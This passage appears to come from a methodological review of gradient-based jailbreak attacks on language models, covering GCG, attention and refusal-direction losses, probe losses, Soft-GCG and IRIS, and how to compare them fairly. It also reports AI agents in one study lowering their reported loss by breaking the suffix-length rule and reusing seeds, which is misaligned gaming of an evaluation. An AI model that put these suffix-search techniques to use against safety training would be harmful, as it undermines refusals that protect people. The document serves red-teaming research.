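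That calculation assumes a fair contest, and the attention term had an advantage. Wang and colleagues chose $w_a$ separately for each model. For Gemma-7B they show what the choice is worth:

| Attention weight $w_a$ | 0 (plain GCG) | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 63% | 64% | 68% | 75% | 73% | 72% | 67% |

The 75% in the main results is the best of these six settings. If the weight was chosen on the same 100 requests used for the main results, as the identical figures suggest, part of the 12-point gain is luck. A weight chosen on other requests would probably still have helped, since every setting beat plain GCG, but perhaps by half as much.

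The extra term also makes each step slower, at 1.6 seconds against 1.2, so plain GCG could run about 670 steps in the time the new attack takes to run 500. In a further test, both attacks ran for 1,000 steps, enough for the loss to level off, on three Llama models with Llama 2's standard system message. The average gain was 4.6 points, but the gain on Llama-3-8B was only one point, from 35% to 36%.

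The same paper reports a much larger gain from changing the starting text than from adding the attention term. Starting GCG from a prompt that AutoDAN had produced raised its success rate on Llama-2-7B from 48% to 86%, a gain of 38 points. The attention term added 5 to 10 points, including the rise from 86% to 91% when it was combined with the AutoDAN prompt.

### An acceptance direction in place of the target string

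*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain from an internal objective in an otherwise familiar setting. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the attack success rate was 62.31% with the paper's loss and 26.15% with plain GCG. The paper calls this loss "additional" at one point, but its description of the method has the loss replace the attack's own objective.

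They start from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that resemble each other in form and length, and record the last layer's activation at the last token of each. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions along which these activations vary most, which reduces each activation $h(x)$ to a point $g(h(x))$ in a plane. If $c_a$ is the average point of the harmless requests and $c_r$ that of the harmful ones, the acceptance direction is

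$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\|c_a - c_r\|},$$

and the search maximizes how far the prompt $x$ has moved along it from the starting prompt $x_0$:

$$\big[g(h(x)) - g(h(x_0))\big]^{\top} e_a.$$

The starting point is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining term is a signed projection onto a single direction. It is much like $h \cdot \hat r$ with the sign reversed, except that $e_a$ keeps only the part of the difference of means that lies in the plane.

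This objective is close to the output because it uses the last layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that layer's activation, so the loss roughly measures how the reply will begin. The early-layer losses of Winninger and colleagues failed because later layers undid the shift, which cannot happen here. The result supports the claim that the target string is a poor objective more clearly than the claim that deep activations are a good one.

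The tests used all 520 AdvBench requests and the HarmBench classifier:

| Model | GCG | GCG with acceptance direction | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with acceptance direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 69.4% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 26.2% | 62.3% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 73.9% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 80.8% | 59.8% | 46.2% |

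With 520 requests, sampling error can't explain gains of 17 to 36 points. Extra steps can't explain them either, since the new attack ran for at most 300 steps and plain GCG ran for 500. The gains with GCG are therefore good evidence that this loss works better than the 2023 loss on these models. With AutoDAN, the new loss made little difference on four models and did worse on the fifth. Lin and colleagues attribute this to AutoDAN's random search, which they think succeeds mostly by chance rather than by lowering whichever loss it uses.

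The stopping rule makes the size of the gains uncertain. At each step the program generates the first 32 tokens of a reply and checks them for refusal phrases. If it finds none, it generates 512 tokens and runs the classifier on them, and the run ends as soon as the classifier labels a reply a success. The same classifier determines the reported success rate. Both attacks follow this rule, but it may not help them equally, because an attack that removes refusal phrases sends many more replies to the classifier, and each is another chance for a false positive. If the classifier wrongly accepts one harmless reply in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an attack that sends it 10 replies gets a false success on about 1% of requests, and one that sends it 300 gets one on about 26%.

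The rule also guards against the new loss's main weakness, which is that moving a prompt too far along the acceptance direction changes its meaning. Lin and colleagues introduced the rule for this reason. In one of their examples, the model answered a harmful request with tips on project estimation. A search that kept going and submitted its last suffix would produce more such replies.

They tested the baseline without the rule on 100 requests per model. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 10% on Llama-3-8B and from 40% to 31% on Llama-2-7B, and stayed at 18% on Llama-2-13B. They give no such figures for the new loss, so its advantage without a judge inside the search could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

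Their own measurements also count against a simple reading of why the loss works. On Llama-2-7B they computed the average distance of each group of prompts from the harmless center, measured along the acceptance direction:

| Prompts | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 72.6 | 45.5 |
| GCG with acceptance direction | 32.6 | 24.8 |

Within each attack, the successful prompts are closer to the harmless center than the failed ones, as Lin and colleagues predicted. But the new attack's failed prompts are closer to it than plain GCG's successful ones. If position along the direction alone decided the outcome, most of those failures should have been successes. Position evidently matters, but so does something else that the target string captures better, perhaps whether the prompt still conveys the question.

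In Gemma-7B's activations, harmful and harmless requests barely form separate groups, with only 8% of the variation lying between the groups. A direction computed from the difference should therefore be a poor guide, yet the new loss still raised GCG's success rate by more than 18 points. Part of that gain may come from no longer requiring the response to begin with fixed wording.

### Subspace Rerouting against nanoGCG

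Winninger and colleagues report success rates for Subspace Rerouting that look like the strongest evidence from the four studies. Attacks using their probe loss succeeded 80% to 91% of the time on four small models, and the baseline hardly worked on two of them.

| Model | Probe loss | Direction loss | Attention loss | nanoGCG | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94%† | 85% | 12% |
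| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14%* | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28%* | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34%* | 53% | 0% |

The starred values come from several attempts per request, so a single attempt would do worse. The value with a dagger is meaningless, because aiming the loss at randomly picked attention heads in Qwen's last layers worked about as well. Every method here breaks Qwen easily, so its results are little help in judging which loss is better. On the other three models, the probe loss beat the direction loss by 30 to 40 points, and the attention loss was weak. The three losses share an optimizer, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their comparison with the baseline.

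The baseline is nanoGCG, an open-source version of GCG that can swap tokens at several positions per step, stores earlier good suffixes, uses a modified loss over the target tokens, and screens candidates with a method that takes less compute before testing them fully. The appendix gives it a generous budget of 500 to 600 steps, with 812 to 1,024 candidates per step and suffixes of 25 to 35 tokens, so too small a search budget does not explain the reported gain. nanoGCG probably started from a row of the letter x, which an example of the prompt format shows as the initial perturbation, while Subspace Rerouting starts from random tokens. This difference probably matters little, because neither start resembles the prompts that gave Wang and colleagues their 38 points.

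The baseline figures rest on uneven numbers of attempts. On Gemma, 44 of 218 nanoGCG attempts succeeded, or 20%. The 53% in the table is the share of requests for which at least one of ten attempts worked. On Llama 3.2 3B, the 0% comes from only 24 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 12%, which would still not close a gap of 80 points.

On Llama 3.2 1B, nanoGCG succeeded in only 13 of 245 attempts, or about 5%, while Tan and colleagues got about 40% from GCG on the same model with GPT-4o as judge. Differences in the judge, the system message, the requests or the target string could each explain part of the gap. Winninger and colleagues filtered responses with a list of refusal phrases, then used a language model as judge and checked ambiguous cases by hand, which is stricter than many studies. But if a competent GCG run can reach 40% on this model, the probe's lead there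 is closer to 50 points than to 80.

Subspace Rerouting also gets more than one attempt per run. It keeps many candidates and, when progress stalls, stores the current best and continues from another. In one 16-second run on Llama 3.2 1B that Winninger and colleagues show, it produced 160 candidate suffixes, 92 of which worked. The suffix with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed with the worst possible score, and the best answers came from suffixes with losses around 0.11. If the success table counts a request as broken when any stored suffix works, the probe loss got dozens of attempts where nanoGCG got one or ten. Like GCG's loss, the probe loss stops ranking suffixes reliably once it is low, as this run shows.

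One of their tables lists nanoGCG's time per jailbreak as 2,181 to 5,610 minutes on the three models where it succeeded, but those figures are surely seconds. They are almost exactly 60 times the 35 to 94 minutes per attempt that another table gives for the same models. The probe loss took 0.1 to 4 minutes, plus about 15 minutes to train the probes once for each model. Per attempt, it was about 14 times as fast as nanoGCG on Gemma and some 300 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the speedup comes from stopping each forward pass at the last layer the loss uses.

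The probes' bias toward hacking requests may also inflate these success rates. Winninger and colleagues took both the 60 harmful requests behind the probes and the requests for the attack from AdvBench, and computer crime makes up 46% of that dataset. On other topics, the attacks tended to make the model change the subject. Besides the Python classes already mentioned, Llama answered nearly all their requests about explosives with cake recipes that promised an "explosion" of flavors. They write that a large share of attacks with long suffixes, or with text placed before the request, led the model to answer an entirely different question.

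### What the gains have in common and what remains uncontrolled

| Study | What picks the suffix | What else differs from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Target string | Nothing for LILA alone; the combination also halves part of the gradient |
| Wang and colleagues | Target string plus attention | Weight tuned for each model; a third more time per step |
| Lin and colleagues | Projection at the last layer | Fewer steps; probably more replies checked by the judge that ends the run |
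| Winninger and colleagues | Probe, direction or attention heads | Optimizer details, starting text, and number of suffixes tried per request |

Together, the studies make a good case that internal signals can guide GCG to a working suffix with less computation than its 2023 loss needs. They come from different teams and use different signals (a change in activations since the start of the run, attention to the suffix, a projection, a probe) and mostly different judges, yet each found some version that beat its own baseline. In most cases where internal signals didn't help, the baseline already succeeded nearly every time, as with Vicuna, or the optimizer barely used its loss, as with AutoDAN.

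The evidence that activations are a better objective than output text is much weaker. The two studies with the tightest controls keep the target string in the loss, and the parts that use activations add about 6 points on average. The two studies that drop the target string report gains of up to 80 points, but in both, the judge or the number of attempts may favor the new attack.

Even the same kind of loss can give very different results. With a signed projection on Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues got a 69% attack success rate, while Cakar and colleagues got 3% using the same classifier. But the two attacks use activations from different layers, and they differ in how many requests each suffix has to work on, how many steps they run and when they stop. The 66-point gap between two versions of this idea is larger than nearly every gain these papers attribute to it.

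Results also vary by chance. Li and colleagues ran GCG ten times to find a single suffix that works on many requests, and the success rate on Llama-2-7B ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. Searches tailored to single requests should vary less, because each average includes 100 or more of them, but one run per setting is weak evidence for a difference of a few points.

None of the four studies tested its attack against a repaired output objective, but results on Llama-3-8B allow a rough comparison across papers. Lin and colleagues raised GCG's success rate on this model from 57% to 74% with the acceptance direction. Huang and colleagues, also using AdvBench and the HarmBench classifier, raised it from 41% to 74% without using activations, by giving GCG the openings of AdvPrefix and more steps. The stopping rules differ, so the comparison is not exact, but a better target string may help as much as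 the acceptance direction on this model.

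## Hold the search algorithm and the computing budget equal

Longer searches usually find better prompts, and some optimizers find better prompts than others with the same amount of computation. To compare an internal objective with an output objective fairly, a tester has to use the same optimizer and the same computing budget for both. Budgets are hard to equalize because researchers measure computation in several units, and two attacks can match in one unit but differ widely in another.

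### Units of cost

A step is one round of an optimizer's loop. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) ran three attacks, AttnGCG, GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 18 requests and what they call an equal budget of 500 iterations per request. AttnGCG, by Wang and colleagues, adds an attention term to GCG's loss. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite jailbreak prompts that people wrote, and PAPILLON writes its own prompts for each request.

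| Attack | Requests broken | Time | Queries to the target model | Tokens used on a paid service | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | 1.0 million | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | 3.8 million | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | none counted | none | none |

PAPILLON uses fewer queries than GPTFuzzer but costs nearly six times as much in dollars. AttnGCG appears to use no queries and cost nothing because it ran on the testers' own graphics processor.

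The two attacks' 500 iterations aren't equivalent either. GPTFuzzer wrote up to 500 prompts and tried each one on all 18 requests. For AttnGCG, 500 steps with GCG's usual 512 candidates would take 256,000 forward passes per request. The final evaluation also gave the attacks unequal chances of success, since the judge scored one reply per request from AttnGCG but could score many from GPTFuzzer. AttnGCG's one success in 18 requests is weak evidence against attention losses, because with so few requests the true success rate could be as high as about 27%.

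Forward passes are a better unit than steps, but they vary in size. The model processes perhaps 75 tokens in one pass to score a GCG candidate. Generating a 500-token reply takes 500 passes, but each handles only one new token because the program stores the earlier results. Counting passes therefore overstates the computation used by attacks that generate many replies.

Floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, correct for this. A common estimate for one forward pass is

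$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

One pass over 75 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so the 256,000 passes of a standard GCG run take about $3 \times 10^{17}$. Operations are probably the fairest unit for comparing objectives on an open model. Counting them still makes attacks that take many small steps in sequence look more efficient than they are, because a graphics processor can evaluate 512 candidates in parallel but must finish one step before starting the next.

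Running time in minutes shows how long a tester waits, but it also depends on the quality of the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own version of GCG with nanoGCG on Gemma-3-12B-it, using identical settings, including 500 steps and 512 candidates. Both reached nearly the same average loss, 0.60 and 0.63, but their version took about 60 minutes and nanoGCG about 149. They attribute part of the difference to nanoGCG repeatedly clearing the processor's memory. Winninger and colleagues used nanoGCG as their baseline. If the same overhead affected their runs, the probe attack's 14-fold and 300-fold speed leads would shrink to about 6-fold and 120-fold against a well-written GCG.

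The number of queries to a remote model matters when a service charges for them or blocks users who send too many. An internal search on an open model sends the remote model no queries until the tester submits the finished suffix. Counting queries therefore favors the internal search, because the count leaves out the computation done on the open model.

### What an internal objective can save

An internal objective can reduce the compute needed to test each candidate, because the forward pass can stop at the last layer the loss uses and doesn't need to include the target string. GCG's loss needs every layer and every target token.

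Cakar and colleagues' signed projection, for example, is measured at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so computing it takes only 44% of the model's 32 layers. If the prompt has 55 tokens and the target string 20, leaving out the target also removes 27% of the tokens. Together these reductions bring the computation per candidate down to about a third, so the internal search could test three times as many candidates with the same number of operations. Cakar and colleagues gave every loss 200 steps, so their success rates could not reflect this advantage.

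Losses on early layers save the most computation, but they have worked worst. The layer-5 loss of Winninger and colleagues never succeeded, and their most successful version, on layers 5, 10 and 14 of 16, could skip only the last two layers. The acceptance direction of Lin and colleagues uses the last layer, so it saves only the computation for the target tokens. A loss that adds an internal term to the target-string loss saves no computation.

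Internal objectives also require a fixed amount of setup time. Winninger and colleagues needed 15 minutes to train their probes, which adds 15 seconds per request when spread over 60 requests. For a tester with only one request, the training takes longer than the search.

Running the search on a smaller model also saves computation. He, Lin and colleagues (*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, 2026) trained text classifiers to withstand attacks, which requires generating a new attack at every training step. They used activations and gradients to find the quarter of the MLP neurons that mattered least to the attack and generated the attacks without them, which cut the operations per training step by about 20%. Their attacks change the activations directly, so the result may not carry over to a search for text.

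All these savings require the weights.

### Fourteen optimizers under one cap

To find out how much the optimizer matters, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 optimizers the same loss, the same 15 harmful requests and the same cap of $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per run. The loss was GCG's target-string loss, and each run optimized a 20-token suffix from a random start. They tested every optimizer on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using three random seeds per request, for 45 runs per optimizer on each model. For each combination of model, request and seed, they ranked the optimizers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks.

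The table shows four of the optimizers. The last column but one is a rough calculation that ignores the cost of gradients.

| Optimizer | Gradient used to propose swaps | Candidates per step | Steps possible with 256,000 candidates | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | From the current step | 128 | 2,000 | about 3 |
| MAC | Current step plus a share of earlier ones | 256 | 1,000 | about 3.5 |
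| GCG | From the current step | 512 | 500 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | None; random numbers instead | 32 | 8,000 | about 5 |

Under the statistical test used, two optimizers differ significantly if their average ranks are at least 1.48 apart. PAL's lead over GCG is just above that threshold, while MAC's lead over GCG is below it. The test probably overstates the significance of these differences, because its 180 runs come from only 15 requests and runs on the same request tend to give similar results. HotFlip, the oldest method, ranked last by a wide margin. It uses the gradient to choose token swaps without checking the true loss.

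RAL, which is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, performed about as well as GCG. The gradient evidently matters less than the number of candidates tested per step. Comparing the methods at an equal number of steps would have hidden this, because RAL would have used a sixteenth of GCG's computation.

RAL would also allow a cleaner test of internal objectives than any published so far. In GCG, the loss affects both the shortlist of tokens and the choice among candidates. In RAL, it affects only the choice, so comparing two losses would show directly which one picks better suffixes. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit can combine RAL with a loss on activations, but they didn't run that combination.

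The ranking correlated at 0.90 with a ranking by how harmful the replies were, as scored by the small StrongREJECT judge. PAL came first at every budget tested. The overall ranking was almost the same at a third of the full budget (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation fell to 0.58 at a thirtieth. Methods that build the suffix one token at a time did better in short runs because they reach a low loss quickly and then stop improving. A tester should therefore report success at several budgets, since a single budget can favor either approach.

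Ranking by loss works here only because all 14 optimizers minimize the same loss. A target-string loss of 0.6 isn't comparable to a probe loss of 0.6, so a comparison of objectives has to rank attacks by how the model's replies are judged. Ben-Tov and Sharif started from the optimizers' published settings, changed some to save computation or to match GCG's, and did not tune them for each model. Their benchmark doesn't show whether the ranking stays the same when the loss is computed from hidden activations.

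### One optimizer with different losses

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested internal objectives in a controlled experiment on one model, Gemma-3-12B-it. They started from a base recipe, with MAC as the optimizer and GCG's target-string loss, and changed one thing at a time. For each variant they optimized 45 suffixes, from 15 requests and three seeds, and appended every suffix to 100 requests that the search had not used. The small StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and each suffix's score was its average over the 100 requests.

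Two variants added an internal term to the loss. The refusal-direction variant used

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 0.75\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$ rises as the activations align more with the refusal direction. Its median score came out slightly above that of the base recipe. The other variant rewarded attention from the template tokens at the end of the prompt to the suffix, with a weight of 100. Its median was slightly below the base. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that neither change gives a consistent gain.

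Changing the target helped much more. They gave each request to a copy of Gemma-3-12B-it with the refusal direction ablated, and used the first 20 tokens of its answer as the target string. This raised the median to more than 1.5 times that of the base recipe, as did matching the copy's probabilities at each of the 20 positions instead of its exact words.

In the cheese example, the copy with its refusals removed might answer the ricotta question with "Ricotta needs only milk and something sour". The search would then look for a prompt that makes the original model open its reply with those words instead of "Sure, here is how to make ricotta".

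Both the refusal-direction loss and the ablated copy rely on the finding that one direction in the model's activations largely controls refusal. This finding helped little as a term in the loss but a good deal in writing the target. This is probably because ablation can act on every layer at once, which no suffix can do, and the ablated copy produces ordinary text that the standard search already handles well. The target doesn't strictly require a refusal direction, though, since Zhu and colleagues got their openings from models that other people had retrained to stop refusing.

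Next, Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized one suffix for ten requests together, with seven seeds. The attention term reached about 1.5 times the base median. Dropping each target token from the loss once its probability exceeded 60%, which uses no internal signal, did about as well. The targets from the ablated copy reached about 2.9 times the base median. Adding the attention term to those targets raised the scores of suffixes optimized for one request but lowered the scores of suffixes optimized for ten.

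The hand-written layout scored 72% in the control run, with only a row of exclamation marks as the suffix. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized suffixes for ten requests inside the layout, two variants scored below 72%. Without the control, they could have reported those two as strong attacks, although the search had made the prompt worse.

The study has several limits as a verdict on internal objectives:

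- It covers one model and one optimizer.
- Both internal terms accompany the target string, so the experiment says nothing about an objective that drops the target. In particular, nobody has put the probe loss over several layers, which worked best for Winninger and colleagues, through a test of this kind.
- The score measures how well a suffix works on new requests. An internal term might still help on the request it was optimized for, which is what most of the earlier studies measured.
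- The weights come from earlier papers, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune them for Gemma-3-12B-it.

The weights could matter a lot. Suppose swap A lowers only the target-string loss, by 0.8, and swap B lowers only the refusal reading, by 0.4. With a weight of 0.25 on the loss and 0.75 on the reading, A improves the total by 0.2 and B by 0.3, so the search keeps B. On a model whose activations are ten times smaller, B would improve the total by only 0.03, and the search would keep A. The same published weights can thus make the internal term dominate on one model but have little effect on another. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect on Gemma-7B, where an attention weight of 50 added one point to GCG's success rate and a weight of 100 added twelve.

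A well-tuned internal term could therefore still give a modest gain. But the base recipe's target string was not tuned either, and replacing it gave the larger improvement.

### A speed gain that comes from the optimizer

Cakar and colleagues present both Activation-Guided GCG, which changes the loss, and Soft-GCG, which changes the optimizer. The 33-fold speedup in the paper's abstract comes from Soft-GCG, which uses the target string and not activations.

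Soft-GCG replaces each token of the suffix with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. For position $i$ it stores a table of scores $\phi_i$, one per vocabulary token, and turns them into weights:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\phi_i + g_i}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise that helps the search avoid getting stuck, and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the run. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and no noise. At $\tau = 2$ the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the model receives a blend of the three. At $\tau = 0.1$ the first token has a weight of more than 0.999. By the end of the run each mixture is nearly a single token, and the program picks the token with the highest score.

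The mixtures are continuous, so the search can follow the gradient instead of testing hundreds of swaps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as three forward passes, while a step of standard GCG takes 512. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. Researchers who combined this optimizer with an internal objective and compared the result with GCG could easily mistake the optimizer's speed for a benefit of using activations.

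The evidence that Soft-GCG also succeeds more often than GCG is weaker. Cakar and colleagues measured success only with the list of refusal phrases and produced one suffix per configuration. In Li and colleagues' ten repeated runs, GCG's success rate with a single suffix for many requests ranged from under 1% to over 55%, so one suffix per method isn't enough to show which is better.

On Google's Gemma 3 models the success rate fell as the models grew:

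| Model | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 100%, with incoherent replies |
| Gemma 3 1B | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% |

Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread their safety constraints over more of the activation space. Ben-Tov and Sharif's results on Gemma-3-12B-it make a simpler explanation more likely. Their GCG runs reached an average loss of about 0.6. If that is an average per token, the typical target token had a probability of about 55%, so a token-swapping search can push the model a long way toward the target.

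The comparison isn't exact, because Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized each suffix for one request, which is easier than finding one suffix for many. But Soft-GCG had a much smaller computing budget. It ran for 500 steps on Gemma. If each step used a batch of ten requests, the whole run used about as much compute as 15,000 forward passes, or 6% of a standard GCG run. Gemma 3 also has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix requires adjusting more than 5 million numbers. Cakar and colleagues name the vocabulary as a possible cause and say they couldn't separate its effect from that of safety training.

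The type of optimizer may also be part of the problem. GBDA, an earlier method that uses the same type of noisy mixture as Soft-GCG, was among the weaker optimizers in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark. However, their version of GBDA keeps the temperature constant, whereas Soft-GCG lowers it, so GBDA's low rank doesn't prove that Soft-GCG would do equally badly.

### Baselines that nobody tuned

Even with the right optimizer and unit of compute, a baseline can be weak if it is run too briefly or with poor settings. In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) compared GCG with a method that edits a model's output scores while it runs. They gave GCG 100 steps instead of the standard 500 and found a 5% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, which they attribute to modern safety training suppressing GCG's suffixes. But on the same model, Beyer and colleagues got 71% to 85% from GCG with its default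 number of steps, and Zhou and colleagues got 40% under a different judge. The short run probably accounts for much of the difference.

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) report the largest controlled comparison of tuned and untuned attacks. They had AI agents write new search algorithms and compared these with 33 existing methods at a fixed number of operations and a fixed suffix length. The main task was to make a model write ten random tokens, so that a search could not exploit the target's meaning. They also tuned the 25 best existing methods with Optuna, a program that tries out settings automatically, with 100 trials each.

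The table shows the average loss on Qwen-2.5-7B for targets that neither the agents nor the tuning program had seen.

| Method | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|
| Best existing method, published settings | 4.02 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 2.45 |
| Written by an agent based on GLM 5.1 | 3.64 |
| Written by an agent based on GPT-5.5 | 2.10 |
| Written by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |

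The method from GLM 5.1 looks slightly better than the baseline with its published settings but is worse than the tuned baseline. The method from GPT-5.5 seems to halve the loss of the published version but improves only slightly on the tuned one. Only the method from Claude Opus 4.6 is clearly better than both versions. The losses vary a lot between targets, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers who propose a new attack to tune the baselines as well, or at least to give the attack and the baselines the same tuning.

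Tuning has to use different requests from the final test. In the tuning runs, loss kept falling on the tuning targets but stopped improving on others. The best existing method had a loss of 1.70 on the tuning targets and 2.45 on new ones. Picking an attention weight or a probe layer by its score on the test requests will overstate the gain in the same way.

The agents also found ways to lower the reported loss without improving the algorithm. In a run against a different model, one agent exceeded the fixed suffix length, tried many random seeds and started each search from the best suffix so far. The loss on its training request fell sharply, but its results on held-out requests did not improve. Human researchers can give a new attack the same kind of advantage without noticing, for example by keeping many suffixes per run for the new attack and only one for the baseline.

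*Claudini* also provides a little evidence on activations. The best existing method with published settings was the part of Li and colleagues' attack that only halves some of the gradient and doesn't read activations. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, then tried adding LILA, the part that does read them, to a continuous search that used the halved gradient. The best version with LILA reached a loss of 1.51, compared with 0.54 for the best version without it, and the agent stopped using activations in its later designs. But it had tried seven variations of the settings without LILA and only one with it, so LILA was at the same disadvantage as an untuned baseline. The task also involved no refusals, so a signal about refusal could not have helped.

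## Test the prompts on other requests and other models

Most of the attacks so far were tested on the same model that the search used, and often on the same request. Universality is how well a suffix works on new requests to the same model, and transfer is how well it works on a new model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) distinguished the two early on. A universal attack uses the same text for any input, and if it also transfers, the attacker doesn't need gradients from the target model. An internal objective can work against a closed model only through transfer.

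### What a sound test measures

Let $S_M(t, Q)$ be the share of requests in a set $Q$ that model $M$ answers harmfully when suffix $t$ follows them. If the search ran on model $A$ with the requests $Q_{\text{train}}$, then

$$\text{universality} = S_A(t, Q_{\text{test}}), \qquad \text{transfer} = S_B(t, Q_{\text{test}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{test}}$ contains none of the training requests and $B$ is another model.

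Suppose models A and B, from different companies, are both trained to decline questions about cheese. A search on A with ten such questions finds a suffix that works on eight of them. On 100 new cheese questions, the suffix works on 50 with A and 35 with B. Its universality is 50%, not 80%, and its transfer score is 35%. But if B answers 30 of the 100 questions without any suffix, the suffix adds only five percentage points. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports this difference instead of the raw rate.

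A tester should also report the score on A next to the score on B. If the suffix worked on only 5% of new questions with A, a low score on B would mean that the search had failed, and would be little evidence about transfer.

The test requests have to differ from the training requests in content as well as wording. Meade and colleagues note that 25 of the original AdvBench requests contain the word "bomb", so a random split of that dataset puts near-copies in both the training and test sets and makes a suffix look more universal than it is.

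One run of the search is not enough to measure its success rate. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a slightly improved GCG three times on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got an average success rate of 31.5%, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. A single run could easily have given 5% or 60%.

Reporting the best suffix from several runs can overstate how well it works. Suppose a search produces 50 suffixes, each of which would work on 10% of all possible requests. If a tester tries them all on the same 50 test requests and reports the highest score, that score will average about 20% from luck alone. Choosing the suffix on one set of requests and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

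### Why an internal objective might generalize, and why it might not

GCG's target string repeats the request, so a suffix optimized toward "Sure, here is how to make ricotta" is scored on an opening that is useless in reply to a question about brie. The refusal direction comes from averages over many requests, and ablating that one direction stops a model from refusing most of them. A suffix that lowers the activation along this direction for ricotta will probably lower it for brie too. GCG can also optimize one suffix for many requests to make it more general, but that takes more compute.

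This argument doesn't extend to a new model. The refusal direction is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on one model's weights. Another model's activations may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) found that linear probes could predict refusal from the early-to-middle layers of all three models it tested, so models may represent refusal in similar ways. But a probe trained on one model's activations generally doesn't work on another's. A suffix is text, so it can be added to a prompt for any model, but a search that lowers the reading on one model doesn't favor words that would also lower it on another.

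Output objectives can be specific to one model too. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3 and Gemma tend to put a blank line and bold type before "Step 1", while Llama-2 uses a single line break. A long target string that specifies such details makes the search optimize for one model's formatting.

### IRIS: the refusal direction added to the target string

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *NonTextual Target Attack*) first tests whether plain GCG produces universal suffixes. The team optimized one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the whole set. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Although each suffix was optimized on only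 one request and one model, they report that some are universal and transferable, but fewer than 10%. On Llama-2, the five best suffixes had an average success rate of 61% and the five worst 0%.

A suffix optimized for one request can work better on a second request than the suffix optimized for that second request. Huang, Shah and colleagues point out that this would be impossible if GCG found the best suffix each time, so its suffixes must be far from optimal and depend a good deal on luck. They also suspect that the target-string loss is a poor guide to whether a suffix will work. On Llama-3, the best suffix had failed on the request it was optimized for.

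They picked these best suffixes on the same requests they used for scoring. This made little difference on Llama-2, where the 88% suffix still worked on 80% of a fresh set of requests. It may have mattered more on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the best GCG suffix from Llama-3 scored 50% when chosen on the test requests, but only 20% in a later test when chosen on other requests. The two tests used different requests, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

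They reasoned that the universal suffixes work by switching off refusal, and built an objective to look for that effect. Their method, IRIS, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}} = -(1-\beta)\,\log p(y \mid q \oplus t) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat r \cdot h)^2,$$

where $q$ is the request, $t$ the suffix, and $h$ runs over the activations of the last prompt token at every layer. The target $y$ is the model's own answer to the request with the refusal direction ablated. If the target has a loss of 4 and the readings at two layers are 2 and 1, then with $\beta = 0.75$ the total is $0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 5 = 4.75$, most of it from the refusal term.

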